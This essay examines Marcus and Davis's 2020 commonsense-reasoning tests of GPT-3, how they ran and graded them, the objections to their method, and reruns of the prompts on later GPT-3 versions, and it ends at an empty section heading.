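# Marcus and Davis's 2020 critique of GPT-3, checked against later models

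## What Marcus and Davis tested and what they claimed

In August 2020, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis published *GPT-3, Bloviator*, a short, critical article in MIT Technology Review about the language model OpenAI had announced that May. They had tested GPT-3 on everyday reasoning, meaning the conclusions about objects, people, time and place that most adults draw without effort. GPT-3 failed many of the tests, and Marcus and Davis concluded that it had almost no grasp of the world it wrote about. They also put every prompt and result online, so anyone can run the same tests on a newer model.

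Marcus is a cognitive scientist, a professor emeritus at New York University, and the founder of a machine-learning company that Uber bought in 2016. Davis has taught computer science at the same university since 1983. In an earlier review, *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence*, they had called progress in the area "frustratingly slow". Several of the 2020 prompts come from examples in their 2019 book *Rebooting AI*.

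### GPT-3 as it was in 2020

A language model takes a piece of text, the prompt, and produces more text, the continuation. It works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the OpenAI paper that introduced GPT-3, described a model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). OpenAI trained it to predict the next token in text from the web, books and Wikipedia.

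A model with only that training is a base model, which continues the text it is given and has no particular tendency to answer questions. One of the 2020 prompts was an unfinished sentence about what toy soldiers in a glass bottle will probably do if you break the bottle. GPT-3 continued it as a multiple-choice quiz, with "be angry" as option a, and then chose that option.

In August 2020 Marcus and Davis tested plain GPT-3, which had not been through instruction tuning, a further stage of training that the chatbots most people know have had. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-3 on answers that contractors had written. The contractors then ranked different outputs, a second model learned to predict the rankings, and the researchers used its predictions as a reward in further training. They did this because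 predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions. The contractors preferred the tuned model's outputs to plain GPT-3's about 85% of the time.

Temperature, which controls how the model picks among the likely tokens, also matters for reading their results. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* explains, for a later family of models, that at temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely token, so a prompt gives nearly the same continuation every time. Higher values make the choice more random. A second setting, top_p, excludes the least likely tokens. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and top_p is 0.5, the model can choose only the first two. A frequency penalty makes tokens less likely once they have appeared repeatedly.

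Marcus had made much the same case against GPT-2 in January 2020. In *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, published in The Gradient, he acknowledged that the model was remarkably fluent, gave examples of it miscounting trophies and cookies, and argued that predicting words is not the same as understanding them.

### How they ran the tests

OpenAI did not give Marcus and Davis access to GPT-3. They said the company put them off indefinitely while giving journalists access, and they called this a serious breach of scientific ethics. Douglas Summers-Stay, a colleague who had access, ran the prompts for them. They blamed this arrangement for the small number of tests.

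Marcus and Davis wrote the prompts to be difficult for the language technology of the day, then tried them out on AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game from the company Latitude. Publishers Weekly (2020) reported that month that players could pay $10 monthly for a version that ran on GPT-3. Whenever the game continued a prompt reasonably, Marcus and Davis dropped it, which made the remaining set harder still. They kept no record of the prompts they dropped. So many of the prompts are about "you" because AI Dungeon works best in the second person.

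On August 2 the game's creator, posting as nickwalton00 (2020), warned people against using it to judge GPT-3. The first output on any custom prompt came from GPT-2, which was meant to keep players from getting free access to OpenAI's model through the game, and Latitude had trained the GPT-3 version further on adventure stories. Marcus and Davis may not have known this, as they wrote only that the game ran on "some version of GPT-3". If they filtered prompts by that first output, they were throwing out the ones that GPT-2 could handle.

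Summers-Stay ran nearly every surviving prompt twice, once at temperature 0 and once at the settings he preferred for his own work (temperature 0.7, top_p 0.9 and frequency penalty 0.5). The authors counted nine prompts that he ran only at temperature 0, but their list has seven. It has 82 prompts in all, 75 of them run at both settings. Some of the 82 are near-duplicates, because the authors reran prompts after finding typos and kept both versions.

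*Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) is a web page that lists all 157 runs under nine headings, from biological reasoning to arithmetic, and labels each one. "Success" means a reasonable continuation, "Failure" means a clearly unreasonable one, and "Flawed" covers anything nearly right or just barely possible. The labels apply to the whole continuation, so a bad second sentence can make it a Failure even if the first was good. In one story, a sack of potatoes sits on top of the flour you need. GPT-3 correctly had you move the potatoes but then said that someone had stolen the butter, and Marcus and Davis labeled the run a Failure. They judged by eye, and their labels are not always consistent. They gave a Success, with a note about a mild non sequitur, to a story about Andrea and Hector on a beach that suddenly switches to someone called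 Carla, but a Failure to a story about a cat that suddenly switches to a pig.

The totals were 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed. Marcus and Davis asked readers not to turn these into a score, which would be 45%, because the way they had chosen the prompts made the numbers "essentially meaningless". They described the collection as haphazard and unsuitable as a benchmark, and firmly discouraged researchers from using it to measure progress. The totals and these warnings appear on the web page. The magazine article showed six failures and linked to the page, but gave neither the totals nor any account of AI Dungeon.

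### The six published failures

In the grape juice prompt, you pour a glass of cranberry juice and absentmindedly add a teaspoon of grape juice. It looks fine, you can't smell it because you have a cold, and you are very thirsty, so you drink it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." Marcus and Davis pointed out that grape juice is not a poison, that the web is full of cranberry-grape recipes, and that Ocean Spray sells the mixture. The complete list includes three other prompts that replace the grape juice with bleach, suntan lotion or lubricant. At temperature 0, GPT-3 put you in hospital in all three, and Marcus and Davis counted these as successes. The only harmless ingredient got the worst outcome, so the ending seems to have depended more on the story's structure than on the liquid.

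In one prompt, you want to serve dinner in the living room, but the dining table is wider than the doorway, so you will have to do something. GPT-3's answer was to remove the door by cutting it in half with a table saw and taking off the top half. Marcus and Davis objected that people would tip the table on its side or take off its legs. If the door did have to be removed, it would come off its hinges, and removing only the top half would not help. A table saw is also built into a bench, so it cannot cut a door that is still standing. At the Summers-Stay settings, GPT-3's answer was to take the table apart, which Marcus and Davis accepted as a success.

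In another prompt, a defense lawyer finds a bad stain on their suit trousers on the morning of a trial. Their bathing suit is clean and stylish, a piece of French couture that Isabel gave them for their birthday. GPT-3 continued the story with the lawyer wearing the bathing suit to court, where a bailiff showed them in. It chose the bathing suit again in the second run. Marcus and Davis suspected that the wording ("However, your bathing suit is clean") had led the model to treat swimwear as a real alternative. They wrote that no lawyer would consider it and that a judge might well find the wearer in contempt.

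In the shortest of the six, someone left their clothes at the dry cleaner's yesterday, has not picked them up, and asks where the clothes are. GPT-3 continued, "I have a lot of clothes." Marcus and Davis read this as evasion and as a failure to keep track of where things are. Marcus had already put the same question to GPT-2, and he reported in *The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020) that it answered "at my mom's house", which is wrong but does name a place.

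To test psychological reasoning, Marcus and Davis used an example from Eugene Charniak's 1972 doctoral thesis. Janet and Penny are shopping for a present for Jack. Janet suggests a top, and Penny tells her not to get one because Jack already has a top. The prompt ends with Penny saying "He will". Marcus and Davis were looking for something like "make you take it back". GPT-3 wrote that he will get a top and had Janet repeat that she would get him one, which contradicts the advice Penny had just given. An earlier version of the prompt ended with "He will make you", and at the Summers-Stay settings GPT-3 gave an acceptable continuation, that Jack will make you feel bad if you give him a top. Marcus and Davis worried that "He will make you" was unfairly hard to continue, so they shortened it, and GPT-3 then failed at both settings.

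Only the last of the six examples comes from the Summers-Stay settings. In the prompt, the narrator is at a party, finds the lemonade too sour, adds sugar, and stirs it with a cigarette because there is no spoon, which turns out to be a bad idea. GPT-3 explained that "it kept falling on the floor", then described an unnamed man who decides to start the Cremation Association of North America, a provider with 145 locations. Marcus and Davis faulted both the wrong prediction and the irrelevant text that followed. GPT-3 had done well on the same prompt at temperature 0, writing that the cigarette butt got stuck in the glass and that the straw the narrator used to fish it out broke. The article included neither this success nor the one with the table.

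### A Masonic lodge and eight eclipses

Some of the unpublished runs went much better. In one, you are on vacation in Fairfield and want to walk to an island. The hotel keeper gives long directions to the only bridge, which is in Newport, and mentions in passing that if you reach Gloucester, the town with the huge stone Masonic lodge, you have gone too far. You set out, but worry about your daughter at college and stop paying attention. Then you look up and see a five-story granite building with a Masonic lodge sign. In GPT-3's continuation, you are in Gloucester and have gone too far. The end of the prompt doesn't name the town, so the continuation has to connect the building with a remark made much earlier among other place names. The run at the other setting also got this right. Marcus and Davis called this one of GPT-3's "more impressive successes".

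GPT-3 did worst on the eclipse prompts, failing all eight runs. In these prompts, an astronaut named Violet Blair stands on the Moon in 2075 and looks towards the Earth. The four versions place her on the near side or the far side while people on Earth are having a solar or a lunar eclipse. From the near side, she would see the Moon's shadow crossing the Earth during a solar eclipse. During a lunar eclipse, she would see the Earth blocking the Sun, with a bright ring of atmosphere around it. The Earth is never visible from the far side, so she would be looking down at the ground, which is sunlit during a solar eclipse and black during a lunar one. In one run, GPT-3 wrote that Violet saw the Moon blocking the Sun, even though she was standing on the Moon.

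This probably doesn't count as everyday reasoning. Many adults would need to work on paper to get all four right, which nobody needs to do for the dry cleaner example. In the eight runs, GPT-3 wrote confidently about a scene whose geometry it had wrong, but the runs are weak evidence of how far it fell short of common sense.

### The four claims

From this material the article drew conclusions of quite different kinds, and it tended to run them together. Pulled apart, they are:

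1. GPT-3 is unreliable.
2. More data "has helped, but only a bit".
3. GPT-3 learns correlations between words, "and nothing more".
4. Nobody should trust it for advice.

The claims about unreliability and trust concern GPT-3 itself, so a better model would not refute them. The other two claims are about a way of building AI. Marcus and Davis wrote that "systems like GPT-3" learn about text and not about the world, and that more data does not make for trustworthy intelligence.

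The examples show that GPT-3 was unreliable. A system that sometimes fails at simple things is unreliable even if its testers went looking for the failures, and each of the nine headings in Marcus and Davis's complete list contains both successes and failures. The tests cannot show how often GPT-3 fails, as Marcus and Davis themselves insisted. They differed from OpenAI on this point mostly in tone. Brown and colleagues at OpenAI had already written that GPT-3's text sometimes contradicted itself and wandered into non sequiturs, and that the model seemed to have special difficulty with "common sense physics", such as whether cheese melts in the fridge.

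The claim about data is weaker, starting with its arithmetic. Marcus and Davis referred to "a hundred times more input data". According to the AI Index (2021), an annual statistical report on the field, GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters to GPT-2's 1.5 billion, and was trained on 570 gigabytes of text. Marcus, writing in The Gradient, put GPT-2's training text at 40 gigabytes. The model had therefore grown about a hundredfold, but the training text had grown only about fourteenfold, or elevenfold using the 450 gigabytes mentioned in the article's last paragraph.

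To judge the "only a bit" claim, one would need answers from both models to the same prompts. Of the prompts for which Marcus had published GPT-2's answers, three appear again in the 2020 list. Both models failed the dry-cleaner question. Asked how many frogs are on a log if six start there, two leave and three join, GPT-2 had said seventeen, and GPT-3 correctly said seven. GPT-2 had the toy soldiers follow you "in there", while GPT-3 made them angry, which Marcus and Davis marked as flawed but perhaps acceptable as fantasy. These answers show some improvement, but three prompts are far too few to measure how much. The rest of the list can't settle the question, because Marcus and Davis had excluded the prompts that AI Dungeon got right. If GPT-3 produced those answers, the excluded prompts were exactly the ones where progress would have shown. Brown and colleagues did make a broad comparison,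 in which average accuracy over 42 benchmarks rose steadily with model size. But they trained all eight model sizes on the same 300 billion tokens, so we can learn little from their result about the effect of more data.

The claim about correlations relies most on support from outside the tests. Marcus and Davis explained "You are now dead" by saying that such a phrase often follows phrases about being thirsty and drinking something. This is plausible and fits the similar prompts about bleach and suntan lotion rather well, but it is a guess about the mechanism, and they offered no search of the training text to support it. To conclude from bad continuations that GPT-3 had learned correlations and "nothing more", one has to assume that a system with any working picture of the world would not have produced them. Marcus had stated this assumption in February, when he said that answering the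 dry-cleaner question requires an internal model of the world and a way of updating it, and that GPT-2 "simply doesn't have that". But a system could have a patchy model of the world, good on Masonic lodges and bad on doorways. It could also have a decent model and not use it while continuing a silly story about a bathing suit.

One of Marcus and Davis's prompts describes a photograph of several painters together, including Klimt and Warhol, and mentions that Klimt died in 1918 and Warhol was born in 1928. GPT-3 concluded that the photograph was a fake. Marcus and Davis marked this as a success and called it seemingly impressive, but they warned against concluding that GPT-3 had compared the two dates and suggested systematic experiments to find out. This advice is sensible, but the same caution should apply to failures, since a bad continuation alone doesn't show that GPT-3 wasn't reasoning.

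The advice not to trust GPT-3 requires only one small further premise, which Marcus had also stated, that an AI does not deserve trust if people cannot count on it to behave reliably. Marcus and Davis advised against asking GPT-3 about mixing drinks, moving furniture, explaining a novel to a child or finding the laundry. They knew that a longer, reworded prompt could get the grape juice example right, but replied that a user cannot know in advance which wording will work. This was good advice for someone relying on GPT-3 in August 2020, but it also assumes that the way a model continues a story shows how it would answer a person who wanted to know something. Only one of the six published prompts, the one about the dry cleaner, asks a question.

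## Objections to the method: prompts, settings and selection

### A story or a question

Critics of the article started with the example of the lawyer in the bathing suit. They argued that a base model continues text, and that this prompt reads like the opening of a comic story, because the narrator would have no reason to dwell on the bathing suit unless the lawyer was about to wear it. On this view, GPT-3 matched the tone and continued the story in the obvious way. The second run that Marcus and Davis recorded fits this view quite well. In that run, GPT-3's output described the bathing suit as clean, stylish and "your only other option".

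The critics made a related complaint about the dry cleaner question. They argued that in ordinary writing, many things besides its answer can follow a question, and nothing in the prompt indicated that an answer should come next. People who had used GPT-3 already knew to include such a cue. Kevin Lacker, in *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* (2020), began his sessions with sample questions and answers.

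The objection explains some failures much better than others. It is plausible for the grape juice prompt, because a character who can't smell, pours something into a drink by mistake and swallows it anyway sounds like someone in a story about poisoning. But moving a table through a doorway isn't a comic premise, and sawing off the top half of the door wouldn't make sense in fiction either. Genre also doesn't explain GPT-3's response to a prompt in which you want to mail an eight-inch plate and your only box measures five inches by five by two. GPT-3 wrote twice that you will have to pack the plate in a box that is too small. One reader also pointed out at the time that if an absurd continuation can always pass as satire, nothing GPT-3 writes will ever count as a mistake.

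Marcus and Davis anticipated the objection about prompts. In MIT Technology Review, they repeated the grape juice story inside a longer prompt, which explained that some mixtures have serious consequences while others are fine, offered two options (dangerous or safe), and ended with "The correct answer is:". GPT-3 chose "safe". But they replied that a user can't know in advance which wording will work.

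This is a good reply for someone who wants to use GPT-3, because a person who can tell which wording produced the right answer already has the answer. It gives much weaker support to the claim that GPT-3 learns only correlations between words, since GPT-3 may have had the knowledge and failed to apply it. The example is also weaker evidence than either side suggested. Random guessing would pick the safe option half the time. The run doesn't appear among the 157, and the article gave no matching run with bleach in place of grape juice, which would have shown whether GPT-3 was distinguishing safe mixtures from dangerous ones or just choosing b.

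### Knowledge and lucky guesses

Early users of GPT-3 concluded from its sensitivity to wording that a failed prompt doesn't prove the model lacks an ability. In *GPT-3* (2020), a blog post about prompts, Arram Sabeti had the model write story openings from four slightly different prompts, five times each, to show how much the quality could change. He wrote that a failure proves only that the prompt didn't work. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer who spent much of that summer testing the model, wrote that sampling can prove "the presence of knowledge but not the absence", a line that other people began quoting.

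The principle rests on the fact that success is less likely than failure to be accidental. People rarely do well on an IQ test by accident, but they can easily do badly because they are bored or dislike the examiner. Similarly, if GPT-3 works out from a Masonic lodge that you have walked too far, it is unlikely to have done so by luck, whereas a failure may come from the wording or the settings. Branwen concluded that critics should try several prompts, check the settings and look at where a continuation goes wrong before announcing that language models cannot do something. That is reasonable, and Marcus and Davis did only a little of it.

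If any success counts, lucky guesses count too. When each guess is right with probability *p*, the chance of at least one right answer in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a question with two options, that is 94% after four tries. One GPT-3 user on AI Dungeon tried about twenty times to get the number of cookies on four plates with two on each. A model that can't multiply, guessing at random among ten plausible numbers, would have an 88% chance of giving the right one at least once in twenty tries. When GPT-3 finally gave the right answer, its explanation was "There are 4 cookies, so the answer is 8."

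A contributor to *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, prompted GPT-3 with a father telling his son that all blargs are schminky but not all schminkies are blarg. GPT-3 defined a blarg as a hairy man with a big nose who likes pink underwear, and a schminky as an ugly person with no sense of fashion or hygiene. The contributor took this as total understanding of the logic, although nothing in the definitions makes every blarg a schminky. Several more tries produced nonsense. The contributor concluded that GPT-3 was perfectly capable of sophisticated logic but thought it was supposed to act like a dumb human. If failures are explained this way, no result can count against the model. The remedy is to report every try and compare the success rate with what guessing would give.

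The same discussion includes a trial in which a user put questions from Marcus's earlier critique of GPT-2 to GPT-3 as an interview with Stephen Hawking. The prompt described Hawking as a very smart man who answers clearly and correctly even when the questions are silly. The character got five of six questions right. He counted the cookies on two plates with one each and, later, on three plates with two each. He said that an anvil would crush your foot and that drinking hydrochloric acid by the bottle would kill you, and he ranked A above C when told that A was bigger than B and B bigger than C. His one wrong answer was eight cookies for three plates with one each, which he called a more difficult question.

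GPT-3 then wrote the interviewer's next line too. The interviewer politely disagreed and said three, and Hawking conceded. The user took this to mean that GPT-3 "knows more than it often lets on". The exchange does show that the model could produce the right answer a few words after the wrong one. It also illustrates Marcus and Davis's complaint, since a person who stopped reading after Hawking's first answer would have thought the answer was eight cookies. The trial doesn't show how much GPT-3 had improved on GPT-2, because the user changed the model and the prompt at the same time.

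### The "yo be real" prompt

In June 2022 Davis tested one of these prompting successes on his own questions. Lacker had found in 2020 that GPT-3 would answer nonsense questions seriously. Nick Cammarata of OpenAI replied that the model had to be told what its character could and couldn't do. *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* reports that he added two examples and an introduction describing a brilliant AI that answers normal questions and says "yo be real" to nonsense, and that this worked. Two years later a LessWrong user called rictic reused the idea in *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, with a prompt telling GPT-3 to say "yo be real" to nonsense and to answer questions about things that actually happened.

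Davis (2022) suspected that GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones, which is easier than separating sense from nonsense. He also saw a flaw in the prompt, because people say things like "yo be real" to meaningful questions that nobody could be expected to answer. So he allowed three replies and gave an example of each: the answer (who wrote the Gettysburg Address), "I don't know" for a meaningful question GPT-3 couldn't answer (what Lincoln's barber was called), and "yo be real" for pure nonsense (how many pieces of sound there are in a cumulonimbus cloud). He then asked roughly 25 questions and published all of them.

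GPT-3 replied "yo be real" to three meaningful questions, including whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system and whether any Dutch landscape painting is within a mile of a hot dog stand. It gave the same reply when asked the name of the prophet Amos's pet lobster, where it seems appropriate. It replied "I don't know" to more than half the questions, including whether someone can put a tomato on top of their driver's license and whether Homer quoted the Gettysburg Address in the *Iliad*. It attempted seven answers and got five right. In one of the wrong answers, it reported a solar eclipse visible in Buffalo on April 7, 2024, just after correctly reporting one on April 8.

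Davis also ran some of the questions with rictic's exact wording. GPT-3 still dismissed the questions it had dismissed before, and it gave wrong answers where it had previously said "I don't know". From a very small sample, he judged that it told the three kinds of question apart better than chance but was "certainly not reliable".

That seems right, and it points to a gap in Branwen's principle. A success may prove that a model has some knowledge without showing which knowledge. Cammarata's and rictic's prompts got GPT-3 to flag nonsense, but it could have done much of that just by recognizing unusual questions. Telling these abilities apart requires questions that are strange but meaningful, and Davis wrote some. Because he expected GPT-3 to fail on them, his results are no better than the 2020 ones as an estimate of how often it fails.

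### Temperature and a trailing space

The settings made a large difference in 2020, though the article didn't mention them. Marcus and Davis labeled each run with its setting but never added up the two groups separately. Counting their published labels gives this:

| Setting | Success | Flawed | Failure | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0 | 48 (59%) | 5 | 29 | 82 |
| Summers-Stay settings | 23 (31%) | 11 | 41 | 75 |

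The gap remains when the handful of prompts that ran only at temperature 0 are excluded. Of the 75 that ran at both settings, 18 succeeded both times, 27 only at temperature 0, 5 only at the Summers-Stay settings, and 25 at neither. If the settings made no difference, a split as lopsided as 27 to 5 would occur about once in 9,000 tries, though near-duplicates in the list mean this somewhat overstates the evidence. Counting a prompt as a success if GPT-3 could ever continue it sensibly, as Branwen does, gives 50 of the 75 (67%), while requiring success both times gives 18 (24%).

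Sampling probably hurt GPT-3's results because one unlikely word can take a story somewhere strange, and the model then continues from there. The grading may have widened the gap between settings a little. At temperature 0, GPT-3 tended to repeat the prompt or itself, and Marcus and Davis didn't penalize this because they thought repetition showed no failure of understanding. At the sampled settings, it tended to wander off the subject, which they usually did penalize.

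Testing at temperature 0 also has a drawback, which Branwen pointed out in a discussion called *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?*. If the most likely continuation of a prompt is wrong, temperature 0 will return the wrong answer every time, even where drawing many samples and keeping the one the model rates most probable would nearly always give the right one. Summers-Stay also ran most prompts at a sampled setting, but only once each, and one failure isn't enough to tell whether a prompt fails nine times in ten or one time in ten.

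For two of the six published failures, the dining table and the cigarette, readers saw the worse of two results. The grape juice, the lawyer and the present for Jack failed at both settings, which makes them better examples. The dry-cleaner question was run only once.

An even smaller change fixed GPT-3's answer to a prompt about a jury. The prompt says that a selection process draws sixty potential jurors and releases 38, and it ends with "resulting in a jury of" for GPT-3 to complete. GPT-3 first produced what looks like a page number from a book, followed by "twelve" and some confused arithmetic about forty-two remaining jurors. Marcus and Davis then found that they had accidentally left an extra space at the end of the prompt. Without the space, GPT-3 wrote 22, which is correct. They attributed the error to the way GPT-3 divides text into tokens. It normally attaches a space to the beginning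 of the word that follows, so a prompt that ends in a space is an unusual sequence for it. They kept both runs in the list, so the typo accounts for one of the 70 failures. The two runs are weak evidence that GPT-3 cannot subtract but stronger evidence that it is unreliable, since an ordinary user would not think to look for a stray space.

### Choosing and grading the tests

Marcus and Davis were looking for failures. Marcus later wrote in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* that he and Davis "like to break things". GPT-3's admirers were also selective, but they favored successes. The post that opened *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* warned that they could retry until they got a good reply, trim off the bad ending, and share only the interesting transcripts, which other people then passed around. Marcus and Davis at least published the successes they found along with the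 failures.

Marcus and Davis's AI Dungeon filter didn't work very well. It was supposed to keep only prompts that the game had failed, but GPT-3 itself succeeded at least once on two thirds of those run at both settings.

Several of the examples are also variants of one another, though *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (Davis and Marcus, 2022) counts about 80 of them as distinct. Four of the 70 failures come from the grape juice story, because Davis and Marcus left out the word "juice" the first time and ran it again. Eight more failures are about eclipses. Five of the 71 successes are about a boy returning a lost wallet to a Mr. Harris.

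Another objection is that Marcus and Davis graded the answers themselves. In one prompt, four children go camping, their tent leaks, and they scare off a bear. GPT-3 had to say what they still had to deal with. It gave the leaking tent in all four runs, and each time it added a comment about the story. It called the story a great book for teaching children about scary situations (Success), a reminder of a life spent trying to avoid problems (Flawed), and a metaphor for how we deal with our problems (Success, with some hesitation). In the fourth run it remarked that "the children are like people" (Failure). In another prompt, adapted from a Sherlock Holmes story, a visitor bends a poker and Charles picks it up, boasting of his own grip. Marcus and Davis wanted some sign that Charles was just as strong, but both continuations stop while he is still examining the poker. They marked one a Failure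 and the other Flawed, for the same reason.

In six of the failures, including the sack of potatoes and the stolen butter, GPT-3 started sensibly and went wrong only by drifting off the subject. Counting these six as successes would raise the total from 71 to 77, or from 45% to 49%, and would hardly change the gap between the two settings. The strictness about stray sentences therefore doesn't explain the overall result, though it does group two different faults together. A stray sentence is fair evidence that GPT-3 rambles, which the article also claimed, but not that it misunderstood the potato story.

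A search of this kind can show that failures exist and are easy to find. Marcus and Davis collected dozens within a few weeks, without direct access to the model. As they warned, such a search can't produce a failure rate. It also can't show that GPT-3 lacked some ability altogether. The eclipse prompts come closest to showing that, but all four versions use the same astronaut and the same kind of story. A proper test would have required rewording the prompts, sampling each version many times, and asking simpler questions about the same facts, such as whether anyone on the far side of the Moon can see the Earth. That would have taken hundreds of runs, and Marcus and Davis had to ask a colleague for each one.

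## The same prompts on later models

In 2020 Marcus and Davis had to send every prompt through Summers-Stay. That ended in November 2021, when OpenAI opened GPT-3 to the public. Over the next year and a half, several people tried the old prompts on newer versions. Only Davis and Marcus ran the whole list, while the others each reported on a few prompts from the six failures that the magazine had printed.

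### Smith's two prompts

The earliest re-run came from Gary Smith, an economist and AI skeptic, in March 2022. Two months before, he had published some of GPT-3's silliest answers to his own questions. When he repeated the questions, the answers had become sensible, so he tried some of Marcus and Davis's prompts and reported two results. GPT-3 now wrote that the cigarette made the lemonade taste even worse, which is a reasonable answer. For the table that is wider than the doorway, it wrote that you will have to serve the dinner in the dining room. Smith called this sensible too, but the prompt was about getting the table into the living room.

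Smith suspected that OpenAI's contractors were writing in good answers by hand, because some answers seemed to improve overnight. When asked whether to start a campfire with a match or a bat, GPT-3 gave no definitive answer one day and gave the match as its answer the next. But GPT-3's output is partly random, and another user who asked the campfire question several times in a row got both "a match" and "either a match or a bat". OpenAI told a reporter that it did not hire people to edit answers, and Smith accepted that he had been mistaken. He had also wondered whether GPT-3 had been trained on the published prompts, a suspicion that is harder to dismiss and that came up again with the later tests.

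### Alexander's six

In June 2022 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, used the old prompts in an argument about the future of AI. He had bet a reader that image generators would soon stop making silly mistakes, and he defended his side in *My Bet* by reviewing Marcus's examples. Alexander argued that each time Marcus found a failure, the next model fixed it within a year or two.

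Alexander began with nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed. The newest GPT-3 got five clearly right and two wrong, and the other two were arguable, so he put the score at five to seven. In one of the arguable cases, GPT-3 said that a speaker who grew up in Trenton was fluent in Spanish. Alexander preferred this to Marcus's answer, since Americans don't tell each other in English that they speak fluent English. When he asked about the person's first language instead, GPT-3 said English. On a prompt about keys left in a pub, GPT-3 placed the keys in the bar only after Alexander had reworded the prompt twice, so he rightly still counted the original as a miss.

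Alexander then reran the six prompts that GPT-3 had failed in MIT Technology Review. In the new completions, you sipped the cranberry-grape mixture to see whether the grape juice had ruined the taste, you took the legs off the table, the clothes were at the dry cleaner's, and the cigarette ash made the lemonade more bitter. Alexander gave full credit for these four. He gave half credit for the lawyer prompt, because the lawyer still wore the bathing suit but the completion warned that it was not normal court attire. He gave no credit for the prompt about Jack's present, in which Penny now said, "He will like a bottom." The total was 4.5 out of 6.

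Alexander also tried similar examples of his own to check that OpenAI hadn't added Marcus's by hand, and reported that it hadn't. He described this check alongside the GPT-2 prompts but did not print the examples, so readers can't verify the result.

Davis made the better objection that retesting only failures can reveal improvement but not deterioration. If a model never changes and passes each prompt at random half the time, then on a rerun of six prompts it has failed, it will appear to fix three on average. It will appear to fix four or more about 34% of the time (22 of 64 equally likely outcomes).

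Something like this did affect Alexander's result. GPT-3 had already handled the table and cigarette prompts in 2020, each at the setting the magazine didn't show, so two of his four clear fixes were on prompts the older model could sometimes handle.

But even odds of a fix are too high an estimate for GPT-3. Of the prompts that Marcus and Davis ran at both settings, GPT-3 missed 30 at temperature 0, and only five of those succeeded at the sampled settings. If the chance of a fix is one in six, four or more fixes out of six would happen less than 1% of the time, so luck alone is a poor explanation for Alexander's score. This calculation is rough, because Alexander didn't give his settings and the six prompts surely differ in difficulty.

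### The whole list again

Alexander's post prompted Davis and Marcus to rerun their own list that same month. They ran 80 prompts once each at temperature 0.7 on text-davinci-002, the version of GPT-3 then publicly available. They counted 40 successes, 32 failures and 8 flawed answers.

Marcus and Davis agreed that GPT-3 had improved, giving far fewer bizarre answers, mostly sticking to the subject and making subtler mistakes. Its answers also varied less. The one about the lawyer, for example, began with almost the same fifteen words as the one Alexander got. But its success rate had risen only from 45% to 50%, and they called the improvement slight. They judged Alexander's six examples more harshly than he did, counting three right, one flawed (the grape juice would not "taste great") and two wrong.

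Many of the remaining failures were milder than those of 2020. GPT-3 failed all four prompts about a bowl of soup without a spoon, usually because it suggested a fork or a straw in an otherwise sensible reply. In one reply, it correctly suggested asking the waiter for a spoon, but added that a fork or a straw would do if there were none.

All four eclipse prompts still failed. One put Violet on the far side of the Moon during a solar eclipse, and GPT-3 wrote that she watched the Moon's shadow move across the Earth, which is the right answer for the near side. In the longest continuation, she hides in her lunar module during a lunar eclipse, wanting to scream but afraid of attracting attention.

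Davis and Marcus cited the frog problem as an example of backsliding. The answer to six frogs minus two plus three was seven in 2020 but five in 2022. This is weak evidence, because the 2020 run was at temperature 0 and the 2022 run was a single sample at 0.7, so the error may have been chance. The Masonic lodge story is better evidence. GPT-3 handled it correctly at both settings in 2020. In 2022 its output correctly placed you in Gloucester, but then gave directions to continue north to Newport, which you had already passed.

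### How slight was the improvement?

The comparison of 45% with 50% has a flaw of its own. The 2020 figure pools two settings at which GPT-3 performed very differently, while the 2022 figure comes from one. Matching each 2022 run with the 2020 run of the same prompt, and keeping the settings apart, gives this:

| 2020 setting | Success in 2020 | Success in 2022 | Newly right | No longer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
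| Summers-Stay settings | 23 of 74 (31%) | 37 of 74 (50%) | 19 | 5 |
| Temperature 0 | 48 of 80 (60%) | 40 of 80 (50%) | 10 | 18 |

Pooling the two settings hid a substantial gain in the first row and a worse result for the newer model in the second. The first row is the fairer comparison because both sets of runs used a temperature of 0.7. If nothing had changed between the two years, a split as uneven as 19 to 5 would turn up about once in 150 tries. The second row's split of 18 to 10 could easily be luck.

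Both rows are imperfect measurements. In 2022, Davis and Marcus otherwise used OpenAI's default settings rather than those Summers-Stay had chosen, and they corrected a few misspellings in the prompts. Several prompts are still near-copies of each other, so the odds above somewhat overstate the evidence.

The grading also changed. Marcus and Davis excused GPT-3 for repeating itself in 2020, but in 2022 they marked as flawed two continuations that did little except repeat the prompt. The newer model also tended to write more, which gave it more chances to make mistakes. One prompt described trying to drink soup with a fork. In 2020, GPT-3 wrote at temperature 0 that this was impossible and you couldn't eat the soup, and they graded the answer a Success. In 2022, the newer model wrote that the soup was too thick for the fork and suggested using a straw or asking the waiter for a spoon. They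 graded that answer a Failure, though it would have been more useful to a diner.

Other labels were too lenient. In one continuation labeled a success in 2022, Mr. Harris insists that a wallet can't be his, even after George tells him that it has his name on it and his bank card inside. Davis, Marcus and Alexander all knew which model they were grading and had taken public positions on how good it was. Shuffling both years' continuations together and giving them to a grader who didn't know which model wrote each one would have settled much of this, but nobody tried that.

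Taking the two rows together, text-davinci-002 was probably much better than the old GPT-3 at the same temperature, so "slight" understates the change. But it still got about half of the full, deliberately difficult list wrong by a strict standard, so the problem was not as close to solved as Alexander's six prompts made it look.

### Specific examples and general problems

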